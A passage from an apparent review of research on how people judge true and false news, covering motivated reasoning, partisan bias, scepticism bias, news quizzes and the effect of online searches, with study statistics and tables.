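Participants rated concordant messages 9.1 percentage points more likely than discordant ones to come from True News (standard error 0.6). The gap was significant at the 0.1% level on eight of the nine political topics, all except the question about journalists. Ratings on neutral questions fell in between, 3.7 points below concordant messages and 4.8 points above discordant ones, so people seem to trust concordant messages too much and discordant ones too little.

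The gap also grew with partisanship. Thaler estimates that it was about 4 points for someone who rates the parties equally and 14 points for someone who rates one party 100 and the other 0. Sex, age, race, income, education and religion made almost no difference to which messages people favoured once party preference was accounted for.

False messages scored 6.0 points higher than true ones, again with a standard error of 0.6. The average rating was 57.4%, so people gave false messages roughly a 60% chance of being true and true messages roughly 54%. Part of this comes from party. When Thaler controlled for whether the message was concordant, the gap fell to 3.4 points. The estimates from that regression, measured from the rating of a discordant true message, are:

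| | True message | False message |
|---|---|---|
| Concordant | +7.7 | +11.1 |
| Discordant | 0 | +3.4 |

Whether a message suits the reader's party affects its rating more than whether it is false, since readers rate a true message that suits their party higher than a false one that doesn't. The fall from 6.0 to 3.4 also implies that about two-thirds of the false messages suited the reader's party, compared with about a third of the true ones. The overall gap would probably be smaller on a list of questions where both parties err in the same direction.

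On neutral questions, people did not trust false messages more than true ones, and if anything trusted them slightly less. This suggests that people don't simply like being told that their first guess didn't go far enough.

The effect is modest. Ratings of political messages earned about 66 points on average, while answering "5 in 10" every time would have earned 75. About three of the nine lost points come from trusting the wrong messages. The rest come mostly from confident ratings, in either direction, of messages that contained no information. These scores imply that the ratings had a standard deviation of about 24 points, so the gap between false and true messages is about a quarter of a standard deviation. The pooled gap for headlines in *Spotting false news and doubting true news* is more than four times as large and in the opposite direction.

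Excluding inattentive people made the effect larger, as one would expect if careless answers add noise. With everyone included, false messages led true ones by 4.3 points, or by 2.6 after controlling for party direction. The gap was clearly above zero either way.

### Changed guesses

Half the participants could guess again after seeing the message. Thaler scored each new guess 1 if it moved in the direction of the message, −1 if it moved the other way and 0 if it didn't change. The average was 0.66, so people mostly followed the message. The average was 0.12 higher for concordant messages.

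They were also slightly more likely, by 0.06, to follow a message that pushed them away from the average guess of all participants than one that pushed them towards it. Thaler concludes that beliefs can polarise even when people receive no information. Most of this effect seems to come from party, though. Controlling for concordance reduces it to 0.03, which is within the range of chance.

The new guesses also help validate the ratings. People followed concordant and discordant messages about equally when they rated them as equally trustworthy. Trust in the source can therefore account for the difference in how far people moved their guesses.

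### The 2019 replication

Thaler registered the 2018 experiment only after running it, which leaves more room for choosing the analysis to fit the data. The July 2019 replication guards against this better because Thaler published the hypotheses in advance. It had 1,050 new participants from Mechanical Turk, 982 of whom preferred one party, and added questions on wages and healthcare.

Participants again trusted concordant messages more than discordant ones and false messages more than true ones, and the second result again held with the control for party direction. All three differences were significant at the 0.1% level. But the effect of concordance was smaller than the 9.1 points in the first study. It was 7.1 points on political questions with the same wording as before and 3.5 points on the others, which suggests that the first estimate partly reflects a favorable choice of questions.

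When topics were tested individually, the effect was significant at the 5% level for climate change, racial discrimination, refugees, gun laws and the parties' scores, but not for gender, journalists or crime under Obama. The crime question clearly illustrates the mechanism, but it isn't the best evidence for it. The tendency to follow concordant messages when guessing again was borderline significant (p = 0.055). The replication had no neutral questions, so only the first sample supports the finding that the gap is confined to political topics.

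### What counts as false news here

False news usually means something like the fabricated articles that Allcott and Gentzkow studied, which make claims about the world that are false for every reader. In Thaler's experiment, whether a message is true depends on the participant's own guess. For example, "The answer is less than your previous guess" is true for a participant who guessed 57 murders per million and false for one who guessed 50.

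Participants' guesses already reflect what they know, so an ideal participant would rate true and false messages equally, and discernment would be zero. Motivated reasoning can then only lower discernment below zero. The experiment was designed to detect this effect and does so well, but it cannot show how the effect compares with that of the knowledge people bring to ordinary news.

The finding is therefore that when people can't tell whether a political claim is true, they give more credit to claims that take them further from the truth in the direction they already lean. This is narrower than "partisans trust false news more than true news". Some real-world news is hard to check in this way. For example, a reader who has already guessed too high about crime has little to check a post against if it says crime is even higher than most people think, but would have much more to check in a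 made-up story about a named person at a named event.

### Misstated medians and second thoughts

The test depends on participants' guesses being medians, so most objections concern the guesses. Many people don't know what a median is and may report an average instead. Someone who thinks the murder rate is probably about 50 but could be as high as 90 has an average above their median. If they report the average, a "less than" message is more likely to be true. This could explain the results if Republicans' beliefs tended to be skewed one way and Democrats' the other. Thaler checked this using the 32% of political guesses that lay exactly halfway between the participant's two bounds, a sign that the belief was not skewed. Skew doesn't seem to be producing the effect, because both gaps were larger for these guesses than for the rest. The concordance gap was 9.9 points, compared with 8.3, and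 the gap between false and true messages, after controlling for party direction, was 5.2 points, compared with 2.6.

People might also misstate their medians on purpose. Someone who is sure that the answer lies between 0 and 20 can guess 20, lose a few points on the guess, and then know that "less than" is true. In the first round, though, participants didn't yet know that they would have to rate a message. If they had started misstating their medians once they found out, their guesses should have become worse and their ratings better. Their guesses scored 76.2 points in the first round and 75.9 afterwards, and their ratings scored 67.2 and 66.4. Neither difference is significant.

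A subtler possibility is that people adjust their guesses towards what they think others would say. A Republican who privately suspects a murder rate of 65 might guess 58 to be safe, and would then have good reason to believe "greater than". This would make people trust both concordant messages and messages that reinforce their errors. Thaler replies that the same habit should show up on neutral questions, where it doesn't. The reply has some force, but the neutral questions are an imperfect comparison because few people have a strong private view about the latitude of the centre of the United States that they would want to tone down. The random-number question even biases the comparison towards true messages. If someone guesses 30 on a whim, there is a 70% chance that the computer's number is higher, and anyone who notices this will be right to trust "greater than".

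Thaler treats second thoughts as the one kind of misreporting that could reconcile the results with Bayesian updating. People may answer the first page hastily, then think harder when the question reappears on the next page and arrive at a belief that suits their party better. Their old guess is then no longer their median, so they reasonably find the concordant message more likely to be true. Thaler answers that people spent about as long on the page with a concordant message (14.6 seconds) as with a discordant one (14.8 seconds), so they don't appear to think more about concordant messages. But the objection doesn't require them to, because if a second look moves people towards their party whatever the message, we would expect equal times.

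Even a small shift could explain the gap that Thaler found. A Bayesian who came to think that the concordant side of the old guess had a 55% chance of being right, instead of 50%, would show a gap of about that size. The changed guesses cannot show whether this shift happened, because such a person would also follow concordant messages more. Asking for the guess again before showing any message would measure the shift directly. Thaler notes that this explanation overlaps with motivated reasoning, since something about the second page must be pulling people towards their party. If this explanation is right, partisans still lean towards what they want to believe, but they do so when they think about the question again, not when they judge the source.

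### The label "Fake News" and partisan cheering

The label "Fake News" may have misled participants, especially in 2018. If some took it to mean a source that sends true and false messages at random, that would be harmless, because each message would still have a probability of ½ from either source and a Bayesian would still learn nothing about the source. It would be more serious if they took it to mean a source biased against their party, because they would then have good reason to suspect Fake News whenever they saw a discordant message. They should also change their guesses more after a concordant message than after a discordant one that they trust equally, since a source biased against their party would seldom send a concordant message. The changes in guesses show no clear sign of this, but Thaler accepts that the data are too imprecise to rule out that some participants read the label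 this way.

Finally, participants may have been responding expressively, which means giving answers that support their side instead of reporting what they believe. Thaler argues that someone doing this would already have shifted their first guess towards their party and would have no reason to shift the second guess further, yet participants' second guesses did move further that way. This argument works for people who pick a number that favours their party and stick to it, but it is less convincing for people who decide afresh on each page to support their party, or who rate a message as true for partisan reasons and then adjust their guess to look consistent. The payments would hardly have stopped them, since only a few cents were at stake on each answer.

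### Later uses of the design

Thaler has run related experiments on which kinds of wishes distort judgement. One tested whether people are optimists who trust good news, using questions whose answers are good or bad for people in general, such as how far deaths from childhood cancer have fallen. Thaler reports that optimism about the world plays a negligible role on these non-political questions. This fits the political results, where one party or the other would welcome bad news about crime or discrimination. Wishes about oneself do matter, since participants in the 2018 experiment trusted messages that they had outscored others, but a separate analysis found that only men did so systematically, while women were Bayesian on average.

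Other experiments test ways to reduce the bias. The 2019 replication was the control group of a larger experiment, which Thaler (2019) registered in *Debiasing Motivated Reasoning Through Learning* as a test of whether people can learn to correct themselves. Participants in the treatment group learn when they have misjudged a message and say whether they think motivated reasoning played a part. In *Debiasing Motivated Reasoning*, Ngangoue, Sticher and Thaler (2023) planned to separate two parts of such feedback. One group learns what its inaccurate ratings have cost, and another reflects on whether motivated reasoning affected them. Both groups then judge news on further political issues.

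These experiments could also help with the problem of second thoughts. If reflection narrowed the gap in trust but left people's first guesses as partisan as before, it would be harder to blame the gap on careless guessing. Thaler is involved in the replication and both debiasing projects, but other researchers can recheck the original analysis because Thaler (2024) made the files public in *Data and Code*.

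## The view that people can tell true news from false

Thaler's participants had already used what they knew to make their guess before they saw a message. People who rate real headlines can still use that knowledge, and in almost every study they rate true news well above false news on average. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* cites a survey of 150 misinformation experts in which 53% agreed that people can tell truth from falsehood and 25% disagreed.

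### The meta-analysis of 67 articles

The same meta-analysis provides the broadest evidence, covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries who rated 2,167 different news items. Pfänder and Altay found 47 of its 67 articles by screening 6,512 search results, and the other 20 through citations and similar leads. Studies qualified only if they measured belief in both true and false items, used real-world news and had an untreated control group. The requirement for real-world news excludes experiments like Thaler's, so the pooled result doesn't directly contradict their findings.

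The articles yield 303 estimates of discernment, of which 298 are positive, meaning that participants believed true news more than false news. The average d is 1.12 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.22), so a random true item would be believed more than a random false one almost four times in five. Participants in every country also believed true news more, though only 6% of participants were in Asia and 2% in Africa.

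A few very skilled readers could produce an average like this, so Pfänder and Altay also scored 42,074 participants individually, using raw data from 22 of the articles. About 80% rated true news higher than false news. Some of the others may have failed to do so by chance, since a typical participant rates only about 20 items.

Sampling error explains only 0.03% of the variation in the estimates, and most of the rest is between groups of participants. Discernment averaged 1.22 in American samples and 0.99 elsewhere. It was also 0.26 lower for political news than for news about COVID-19, though this difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). The average of 1.12 therefore combines studies with real differences, including in their choice of news items.

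### How error and scepticism are computed

Discernment doesn't show which mistakes people make. To measure that, Pfänder and Altay take the best possible rating for each kind of news and calculate how far people fall short of it. On a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), the best rating is 1 for a true item and 0 for a false one. If T and F are the average ratings of true and false news, the error is 1 − T for true news and F for false news. The scepticism bias is the difference:

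Scepticism bias = (1 − T) − F = 1 − (T + F)

Averaged across the studies without weighting by sample size, T is 0.60 and F is 0.36. The errors are 0.40 and 0.36, so the scepticism bias is 0.04. Under the formula, the bias is positive whenever the average of T and F is below the midpoint of the scale, and here that average is 0.48.

The pooled scepticism bias is 0.32 in standardised units, and 203 of the 303 estimates are positive. Of the participants, 59% lean towards scepticism.

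This finding is less robust than the one on discernment. The scepticism bias was 0.51 on four-point scales and practically zero on seven-point scales. It was 0.23 for bare headlines and 0.56 for headlines with a picture and an opening line, perhaps because people distrust anything that looks like a Facebook post. The calculation is also valid only if the midpoint of the scale means "undecided". In *Spotting False News and Doubting True News, A Meta-Analysis of News Judgments*, a thesis-chapter version of the paper, Pfänder and Altay (2025) report that 69% of the estimates come from scales with fully symmetrical labels. They dropped one article because four of its five answer options were degrees of "credible", which had produced a scepticism bias as large as 2.54.

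### Party agreement and doubt

In 31 of the samples, spread over 14 articles, participants rated both concordant and discordant news. Discernment was about the same for both, with a difference of 0.08 that could easily be chance. The scepticism bias, however, was −0.20 for concordant news and 0.58 for discordant news. An invented example shows how party can shift one measure and leave the other alone:

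| | True | False | Discernment | Scepticism bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordant | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.22 | −0.10 |
| Discordant | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

Party lowers both ratings in the second row by 0.14. These readers separate true from false equally well on both sides, but they doubt everything that hurts their party. (Whether a false story that suits a party beats a true one that doesn't is a separate question.)

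Pfänder and Altay conclude that people are too sceptical of news they dislike, but not too gullible about news they like. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less certain because gullibility only just missed statistical significance, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.01. Adding neutral headlines, as they suggest, would test this better. Thaler, who used neutral questions for comparison, found bias in both directions.

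### A monthly quiz on the news

Most headline studies use whatever items the researchers choose. *Is Journalistic Truth Dead* (Angelucci and Prat, 2024) uses a fixed procedure instead. Every week, three journalists each picked the five most important of about 80 Reuters stories on US national politics. At the end of the month, Angelucci and Prat dropped stories that weren't about the federal government, one journalist grouped the rest by event, and all three journalists ranked the events. The top three events became short true statements, such as "The US Senate acquitted Trump of impeachment charges."

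The journalists invented the false statements for nine of the twelve quizzes in the main analysis. They matched the length and style of the true statements and avoided simply denying real events. For the other three quizzes, the economists used claims that Snopes had rated false in the previous four weeks.

Between June 2019 and March 2022, 8,437 Americans took the quizzes through the polling company YouGov. They saw six statements, knew that exactly three were true, and had 60 seconds to pick them. They earned a dollar if they picked all three. Among participants who selected exactly three statements, 75% chose the average true statement and 25% chose the average false one. The figure for false statements was 25% both for those journalists had invented and for those taken from Snopes.

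Angelucci and Prat then fit a model in which each person assigns log odds, *z*, to each statement being true:

*z* = γθδ<sup>*t*</sup> + α*bp* + λ + η

Here γ is how easy the statement is to recognise as true (when positive) or false (when negative), and θ is the person's discernment. Because memory fades, the product of γ and θ is multiplied by δ, estimated at 0.85, for each of the *t* months since the news. In the party term, *b* measures how well the statement reflects on Republicans, *p* is 1 for a Republican, −1 for a Democrat and 0 for an independent, and α sets the strength of the effect. The term λ is general trust or distrust of news, and η is random variation. People pick the three statements with the highest *z*. Since λ raises or lowers *z* equally for all six statements, it doesn't affect the choice, so the quiz measures discernment without scepticism bias.

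The model can also predict an easier task, choosing between one true and one false statement. If *D* is the gap between the predictable parts of their log odds, then

P(picks the true one) = e<sup>*D*</sup> / (1 + e<sup>*D*</sup>)

A gap of 1.5, for example, gives 82%, which is also the average that the model predicts for a typical recent pair.

### How confident people are

A person may pick the true story on a hunch. To separate hunches from firm beliefs, Angelucci and Prat ask how many people would risk *x* dollars to win one on the story they think is true. Such a bet makes sense only for someone who considers that story at least *x* times as likely as the other, so the formula is the same with *D* − ln *x* in place of *D*. At 9 to 1, someone with a gap of 1.5 bets on the true story 33% of the time and on the false one 2% of the time. The average over all people and pairs is higher, because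 some pairs are very easy:

| Odds required | Bet on the true story | Bet on the false story | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 47% | 3% | 50% |
| 3 to 1 | 66% | 8% | 26% |
| 2 to 1 | 72% | 11% | 17% |

The first row shows the study's best-known result. 47% confidently choose the true story, 3% confidently choose the false one, and half are uncertain. The 3% should reassure anyone who fears that the public widely believes false news.

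These bets are hypothetical. The quiz shows only how people rank the statements, because the best strategy is to pick the three most likely ones, even if others are almost as likely. The model converts these rankings into odds by assuming a standard spread for the random term. If all the log odds were twice as far apart, people would make the same choices in the quiz, but 66% would take the 9-to-1 bet on the true story and 8% would take it on the false one. The 82% figure doesn't depend on this assumption, so it is safer to quote.

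Party makes little difference. Partisans pick the true story 83% of the time when it reflects well on their party and 81% when it doesn't. Older white men with degrees and higher incomes pick it 89% of the time, compared with 71% for younger, poorer women from ethnic minorities without degrees. Party matters more as news gets older. For stories that reflect very well or very badly on a person's party, the party gap grows from 4 points when the story is fresh to 6 points two months later. This fits Thaler's results, where party had a clear effect on people who had little knowledge left to draw on.

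### A paid test on mixed news

The quiz covers only the biggest political stories. Assenza, Cardaci and Huber (2024), in *Fake News*, used a broader set of 20 headlines on topics including crime, science, health and politics. Half came from mainstream outlets such as the *New York Times* and Fox News, and half from alternative ones such as Breitbart and Naturalnews.com. Fact-checkers had found ten of them true and ten false, but participants didn't know how many were true. In the summer of 2021, 2,413 Americans read the headlines as plain text and answered yes or no when asked if each was accurate.

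Each correct answer earned $5 for charity, but only for two participants drawn at random. A correct answer therefore added less than half a cent to the expected donation, so the payment can't have made participants much more attentive.

On average, participants judged 62% of the headlines correctly. They did about equally well on true headlines (62.6%) and false ones (62.0%), so they showed virtually no bias towards scepticism. Almost a quarter got fewer than half right. If everyone had the same 62% chance on every headline, only about 9% would do that badly, so people clearly differ in ability. Few seem to know how able they are, since 83% described their ability to spot false information as good or very good.

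Assenza and colleagues report almost the same numbers as the meta-analysis but reach what sounds like the opposite conclusion, that the average citizen performs poorly. Their participants accepted 63% of true headlines and 38% of false ones, while the unweighted average ratings in the meta-analysis are 0.60 and 0.36. The two teams disagree mainly about how to describe a gap of 24 or 25 points.

A reader who is right 62% of the time is a poor guide to any single story, but combining readers' judgments can improve accuracy. If 25 such readers made errors independently, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. Real readers tend to fall for the same headlines, so combining their judgments would help less. Even so, *Spotting false news and doubting true news* cites studies in which small groups of ordinary people did as well as professional fact-checkers.

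### The choice of items

The main objection to all this evidence is that a researcher can make people look discerning or gullible by choosing which news items to test. Angelucci and Prat give the example of a 1993 study by Price and Zaller, in which 65% of people recalled a trip by President Bush to Europe and 14% recalled a debate in Congress on health insurance. A study that used only the first story would have made Americans look much better informed than one that used only the second.

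Results in their own quizzes varied widely with the stories used. In February 2020, 95% of participants picked the true story of Trump's acquittal by the Senate, and only 7% picked an invented one about a tape of Trump supporting abortion. In October 2019, however, 45% picked an invented story about a vaping case on its way to the Supreme Court, while 36% picked a true one about farmers' frustration over biofuel policy. In May 2020, 63% believed an invented story that donations to Trump's campaign had risen, almost as many as believed each of the three true stories.

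Critics have reason to think the usual items make the task too easy. False stories that reach fact-checkers tend to be more sensational and more slanted than ordinary news, and readers may notice this. Some participants may also have seen the fact-check, and Pfänder and Altay accept that the work of fact-checkers may account for part of the discernment they measure. True items usually come from mainstream outlets and often concern events most people have heard of, such as the Senate's acquittal of Trump, which participants can recognize from memory without any skill at judging news.

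The two American tests suggest that knowledge matters a lot. Men did better than women on the quiz about federal politics, while women did better on the mixed headlines. Assenza and colleagues attribute this to men's greater interest in politics. A degree helped with the political quiz but not with the mixed headlines. In the quiz, interest in politics predicted discernment more strongly than age, education or income did.

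Defenders can reply that people still have some ability to tell true news from false when the false stories are harder to spot. When Angelucci and Prat paired each true story with the most plausible false one from the same month, the predicted share who picked the true story fell from 82% to 74%. Choosing the false story to suit each person's party and background lowered it only to 73%, because people of all kinds found the same false stories plausible. Defenders can also reply that the reliance on knowledge is a weakness only if the aim is to measure skill apart from knowledge, since people can also use what they know when they see a false story in daily life.

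### Fresh and popular articles

A stronger test is to select items by popularity and ask people about them before any fact-check appears. *Testing the Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News* criticises earlier studies because researchers picked the articles themselves, regardless of popularity, and its own method removes that choice. Three papers in the meta-analysis likewise used software to collect headlines as outlets published them. With 10,170 participants, all American, they found lower discernment than the average study and a bias towards belief instead of doubt. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that people err towards scepticism, because researchers had the least say over the items in these studies.

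For *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) took the most popular article each day from each of five groups of websites. Two groups were mainstream, one liberal and one conservative, and three were low-quality sites that leaned left, right or neither way. Participants usually read the full article on its original site within two or three days of publication. They could call its central claim true, call it false or misleading, or say that they couldn't tell. Professional fact-checkers from national news organisations, usually five per article, judged the article at about the same time, and their most common verdict was treated as the correct answer.

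People who were not told to search for more information could still tell true from false fairly well when the news was fresh and popular, at least when the true articles came from mainstream sites. They called 65% to 80% of true mainstream articles true. The increases that Aslett and colleagues report imply that people also called roughly 30% to 37% of false articles true in the first four of the five studies.

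The fact-checkers often disagreed, however. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This gives defenders of the view another reply, because doubtful verdicts make readers look worse at judging news than they are. If people believe 75% of true articles and 25% of false ones, but a fifth of the articles labelled false are really true, they will seem to believe 35% of false news. But the disagreement also counts against the defenders. If professionals can't agree on which of the most popular new articles are false, the clear-cut falsehoods in a typical headline study are a poor sample of what people have to judge.

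### Searching online to check a story

People outside an experiment can also look a story up, and one might expect that to improve their judgement. Aslett and colleagues tested this by encouraging some participants to search online before rating an article. In two studies they compared separate groups. In the other three, the same people rated an article, searched, and rated it again. The table gives the change in the share who called an article true, in percentage points:

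| Study | Comparison | False articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate groups, new articles | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | Before and after, new articles | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3 | Before and after, articles months old | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | Before and after, new COVID-19 articles | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5 | Separate groups, searches recorded | +10.7 | +15 |

Searching made people more likely to believe false articles in all five studies, by about a fifth in the first four. In study 2, 17.6% of those who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed their answer to false.

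The recorded searches in study 5 suggest why. Searches about false articles brought up at least one unreliable news site for 38% of people, compared with 15% for true articles. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Of the searches that used that phrase, 63% returned unreliable results, while searches that used "famine" without "engineered" returned none. People who pasted in the headline or web address also got unreliable results, since reliable outlets rarely use the wording of a false story. Belief rose among people whose results included a good deal of unreliable news, but not among those who saw only very reliable sites. But Aslett and colleagues didn't assign the results at random, and people who search badly may also be easier to convince.

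The last two columns of the table matter equally for discernment. In the two studies with separate groups, searching raised belief in true articles more than in false ones, so it mostly made people more willing to believe. In the before-and-after studies, belief in false articles rose more, and discernment fell. The effect on false articles is also less certain than the five results suggest. When the analysis covered only articles whose verdict no single fact-checker could have changed, the effect kept its direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of four studies. The experiments still undermine the hope that people who struggle to judge a headline will find out whether it is true by looking it up.

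### The share of false items

Headline studies also tend to show participants as many false items as true ones, although most of the news people see is true. Aslett and colleagues drew three of their five daily articles from low-quality sites, yet their fact-checkers rated only 37 of one batch of 155 articles false or misleading.

The share of false items changes which mistakes matter most. Take the readers in the paid test, who believed 38% of false headlines and doubted 37% of true ones, and give them 1,000 stories:

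| | 500 of 1,000 stories false | 50 of 1,000 stories false |
|---|---|---|
| False stories believed | 190 | 19 |
| True stories doubted | 187 | 356 |

In the second column, which uses an invented share of 5%, people wrongly doubt true news almost 19 times as often as they wrongly believe false news. Pfänder and Altay use this kind of reasoning to argue that doubt about true news may harm public knowledge more than belief in false news does, and that interventions should also try to raise trust in reliable reporting.

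The calculation assumes that people judge stories the same way in both settings, which is doubtful. A test in which half the items are false gives people good reason to be suspicious, and *Spotting false news and doubting true news* cites evidence that seeing a lot of false information makes people more sceptical of news in general. People scrolling through a feed, where nobody asks them about accuracy, may also be less discerning and less sceptical than they are in a survey. Defenders answer that people protect themselves in other ways, mostly by avoiding sources they don't trust, so they seldom have to spot a false story.

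Low discernment is also not always a reason to doubt more. When only 50 of 1,000 stories are false, the readers in the table make 375 mistakes. Someone who believed every story would have no discernment but would make only 50 mistakes. That person would be better informed than the readers in the table, unless believing one false story does more damage than doubting several true ones.

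## The view that party agreement counts for more than truth

People can rate true news above false news on average and still believe a false story that suits their party more than a true one that doesn't. Someone who does this will become misinformed in a predictable direction, even if they are fairly good at telling true news from false overall.

Partisans believe false news that favours their party more than true news that goes against it whenever partisan bias is larger than discernment. If each kind of headline carries equal weight, the difference in belief equals partisan bias minus discernment. In the studies that Pfänder and Altay pooled, partisan bias was smaller than discernment. Their estimates of scepticism bias for concordant and discordant news imply a partisan bias of about 0.4 standard deviations, while average discernment was 1.12.

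### Headlines about Trump

The main evidence that party can outweigh truth comes from Schwalbe, Joseff and colleagues (2024), in *When politics trumps truth*. They recruited American adults online in early 2020, when Donald Trump was running for re-election, and matched the sample to the census. They searched for patterns in a discovery sample of about 630 people, then registered their hypotheses and tested them on a validation sample of more than 1,100.

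Every test headline was about Trump. The researchers picked twelve true ones, half of them obviously true in their view and half less so. They also made up twelve false ones, six that were clearly false but not outrageous and six that were outlandish. Half of each group flattered Trump and half made him look bad. The false headlines included "Trump Beats Grandmaster Chess Champion" and a story that Trump had dressed as the Pope for a Halloween gala with orgies.

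Participants thought the study was about memory and communication. Each saw eight of the Trump headlines mixed with eight on other subjects, all without outlet names, and rated how likely each headline was to be true, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely), with 3 meaning "reasonably likely". People with no firm view of Trump gave the flattering and unflattering headlines almost the same average rating (2.51 and 2.52), so neither set seems to have been more plausible in itself.

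The main result rests on 862 people in the validation sample who supported or opposed Trump and saw both true and false news. The statistical model that Schwalbe and colleagues fitted to their ratings implies these averages:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Concordant | 3.58 | 2.96 |
| Discordant | 2.32 | 1.90 |

Truth raised ratings by 0.51 points and party agreement raised them by 1.17. Participants rated false headlines that agreed with their party 0.65 points higher than true headlines that didn't (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.75). Allowing for the chance that other headlines would have given different results widens the interval to 0.35 to 0.93, still well above zero. Dolan (2024), in *Troubling study shows "politics can trump truth" to a surprising degree*, quotes the researchers as putting the effect of party at 1.4 to 2.2 times that of truth. Party mattered even more relative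 to truth when participants said how likely they were to share each story, with party agreement adding 0.66 points and truth 0.18.

These ratios depend heavily on which false headlines are used. In the discovery sample, true headlines averaged 2.95, the less outrageous false ones 2.80 and the outlandish ones 2.11, so almost all the discernment came from the outlandish headlines. If the less outrageous headlines had been the only false ones, the effect of party agreement would have been roughly eight times that of truth. With only the outlandish ones, the two effects would have been nearly equal. But even outlandish headlines that suited people's views scored slightly higher than true ones that didn't, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

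### Resistance to unwelcome truths

Schwalbe and colleagues also conclude that people are more prone to reject true news they dislike than to believe false news they like. They base this on the gap between ratings of concordant and discordant headlines, which was about 1.3 points for true headlines and 1.1 for false ones.

The gap alone does not show that party agreement counts for more than truth, because it would also widen if people were especially ready to believe true news that suited them. In the same data, participants separated true from false news better when the news suited them (by 0.62 points) than when it did not (0.42). *Hungarian, lazy, and biased* (2023) reports the same pattern in a representative Hungarian sample.

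Distance from the ideal rating supports the conclusion better. Unwelcome truths were rated 2.7 points below the ideal of 5, while welcome falsehoods were rated 2.0 points above the ideal of 1. But the scale has no neutral midpoint, so someone who is undecided might well choose 2 ("slightly likely") over 3 ("reasonably likely"), which would make people look more sceptical than they are.

Another complication is that all the true headlines concerned Trump's policies and performance as president, while nine of the twelve false ones concerned his character. Supporters and opponents may simply disagree more about his performance. In the discovery sample, party mattered more for false headlines about performance than for the other false headlines, but this difference was not clear in the validation sample.

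### Who shows the bias

The lead of welcome falsehoods over unwelcome truths was no smaller among more educated people. In the validation sample, it was 0.46 standard deviations among people without a bachelor's degree, 0.47 among those with one and 0.57 among those with an advanced degree.

Schwalbe and colleagues measured reasoning skill with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the discovery sample, people with high scores were somewhat better at telling welcome truths from unwelcome falsehoods (a correlation of 0.13), but no better at telling unwelcome truths from welcome falsehoods (a correlation of zero). The researchers call this pattern "selective accuracy".

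The best predictors of bias were political. People showed more bias if they thought their own side was more objective than the other, held extreme views about Trump or got their news mostly from one side. These are correlations, so one-sided news could cause the bias, result from it or both. Hubeny and colleagues found no robust link between partisan bias and any of 15 individual traits, although the bias explained a good deal of the belief in false claims. Political commitments may therefore predict who is biased better than general habits of thought do.

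### Why an earlier review found the opposite

Stanford University's *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth* reports that a 2021 review concluded that truth affected people's judgements more than four times as much as party did. The Stanford team points to three differences in method. Earlier researchers used existing headlines, showed where each came from and told participants what the study was about.

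All three could make truth count for more. Participants may remember a real hoax from a fact-check, but they can't have seen one for a headline that psychologists have just invented. Participants who know the study is about false news are probably on guard against it. The outlet's name may matter most. In many headline studies, the true items carry the name of a mainstream outlet and the false ones that of a dubious website, so participants can score well by judging the source and ignoring the claim.

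The choice of subject also matters. Few topics divide Americans as sharply as Trump, and the researchers grouped participants by their view of him. When they instead grouped participants as Democrats and Republicans, the lead of welcome falsehoods fell from 0.46 to 0.35 standard deviations.

Schwalbe and colleagues changed all these features at once, so their data cannot show how much each one contributes. The review and the experiment don't contradict each other, because each ratio describes a particular set of headlines shown in a particular way.

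### Changing the outlet's name

Partisans might also believe false news because their favourite network reported it. In *Partisan motivated reasoning and misinformation in the media*, Clayton, Davis and colleagues (2019) tested this in July 2017 with 3,932 people from Mechanical Turk. Each read a short excerpt about health care reform with a CNN header, a Fox News header or no header. The last sentence stated either, truthfully, that young adults could stay on their parents' insurance until they turned 26 under the new bills in Congress or, falsely, that they would lose this cover at 18.

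The content mattered more than the outlet to both Republicans and Democrats. The researchers had expected Republicans to find the false version more accurate under the Fox header and Democrats to find it more accurate under the CNN header.

Clayton and colleagues chose a rule that both parties liked, so that neither version would favour one side. Their result suggests that the name of a partisan's preferred network does little by itself when the story has no slant. It doesn't show that party agreement is unimportant. The test was also fairly easy, since 81% of Americans in an earlier national survey believed that the existing health care law contained the rule. And because CNN and Fox are both major networks, the experiment doesn't show how much people learn from seeing that a story comes from an obscure website.

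### Truth sensitivity and partisan bias

In four experiments in 2021, reported in *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, Gawronski, Ng and Luke showed 2,423 Democrats and Republicans 60 headlines each, taken from the internet with the outlets' names removed. Thirty headlines were true and thirty were false, and each set had 15 slanted toward each party. Depending on the experiment and group, participants said whether each headline was true, whether they would share it online, or both.

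The psychologists applied signal detection theory separately to concordant and discordant headlines. Truth sensitivity is the average of the two d′ scores. Partisan bias is the difference between the two cut-offs:

Partisan bias = c<sub>discordant</sub> − c<sub>concordant</sub>

A positive value means that people demand less of a headline that suits their party before they call it true.

Participants distinguished true headlines from false ones reasonably well, but they also showed a large partisan bias. This ability was almost unrelated to the bias, so people who were good at spotting falsehoods were about as biased as everyone else. In the second experiment, some participants had seven seconds per headline, while others had unlimited time and instructions to think carefully. The latter group was slightly better at telling true headlines from false ones but just as biased.

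People were choosier about what they would share than about what they would believe, but in the first three experiments they were no more willing to share true headlines than false ones. Partisan bias was about as strong for sharing as for belief. In the fourth experiment, half the participants had to judge whether each headline was true before deciding whether to share it. This made their sharing only slightly more sensitive to truth but reduced partisan bias more, mainly because they became more reluctant to share headlines that suited their side.

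Gawronski and colleagues then asked which score better predicts who believes false headlines. They calculated both scores from answers to half the headlines and used the scores to predict answers to the other half, so that no answer was used to predict itself. Partisan bias was the stronger and more consistent predictor. People with more partisan bias believed more false headlines that suited their party and fewer that didn't.

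Because these effects are opposite, they largely cancel when a person sees equal numbers of both kinds. Partisan bias therefore has more effect on which falsehoods people believe than on how many. That number depends more on their general readiness to call things true, which this analysis left out. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) treats that readiness as a third factor alongside truth sensitivity and partisan bias.

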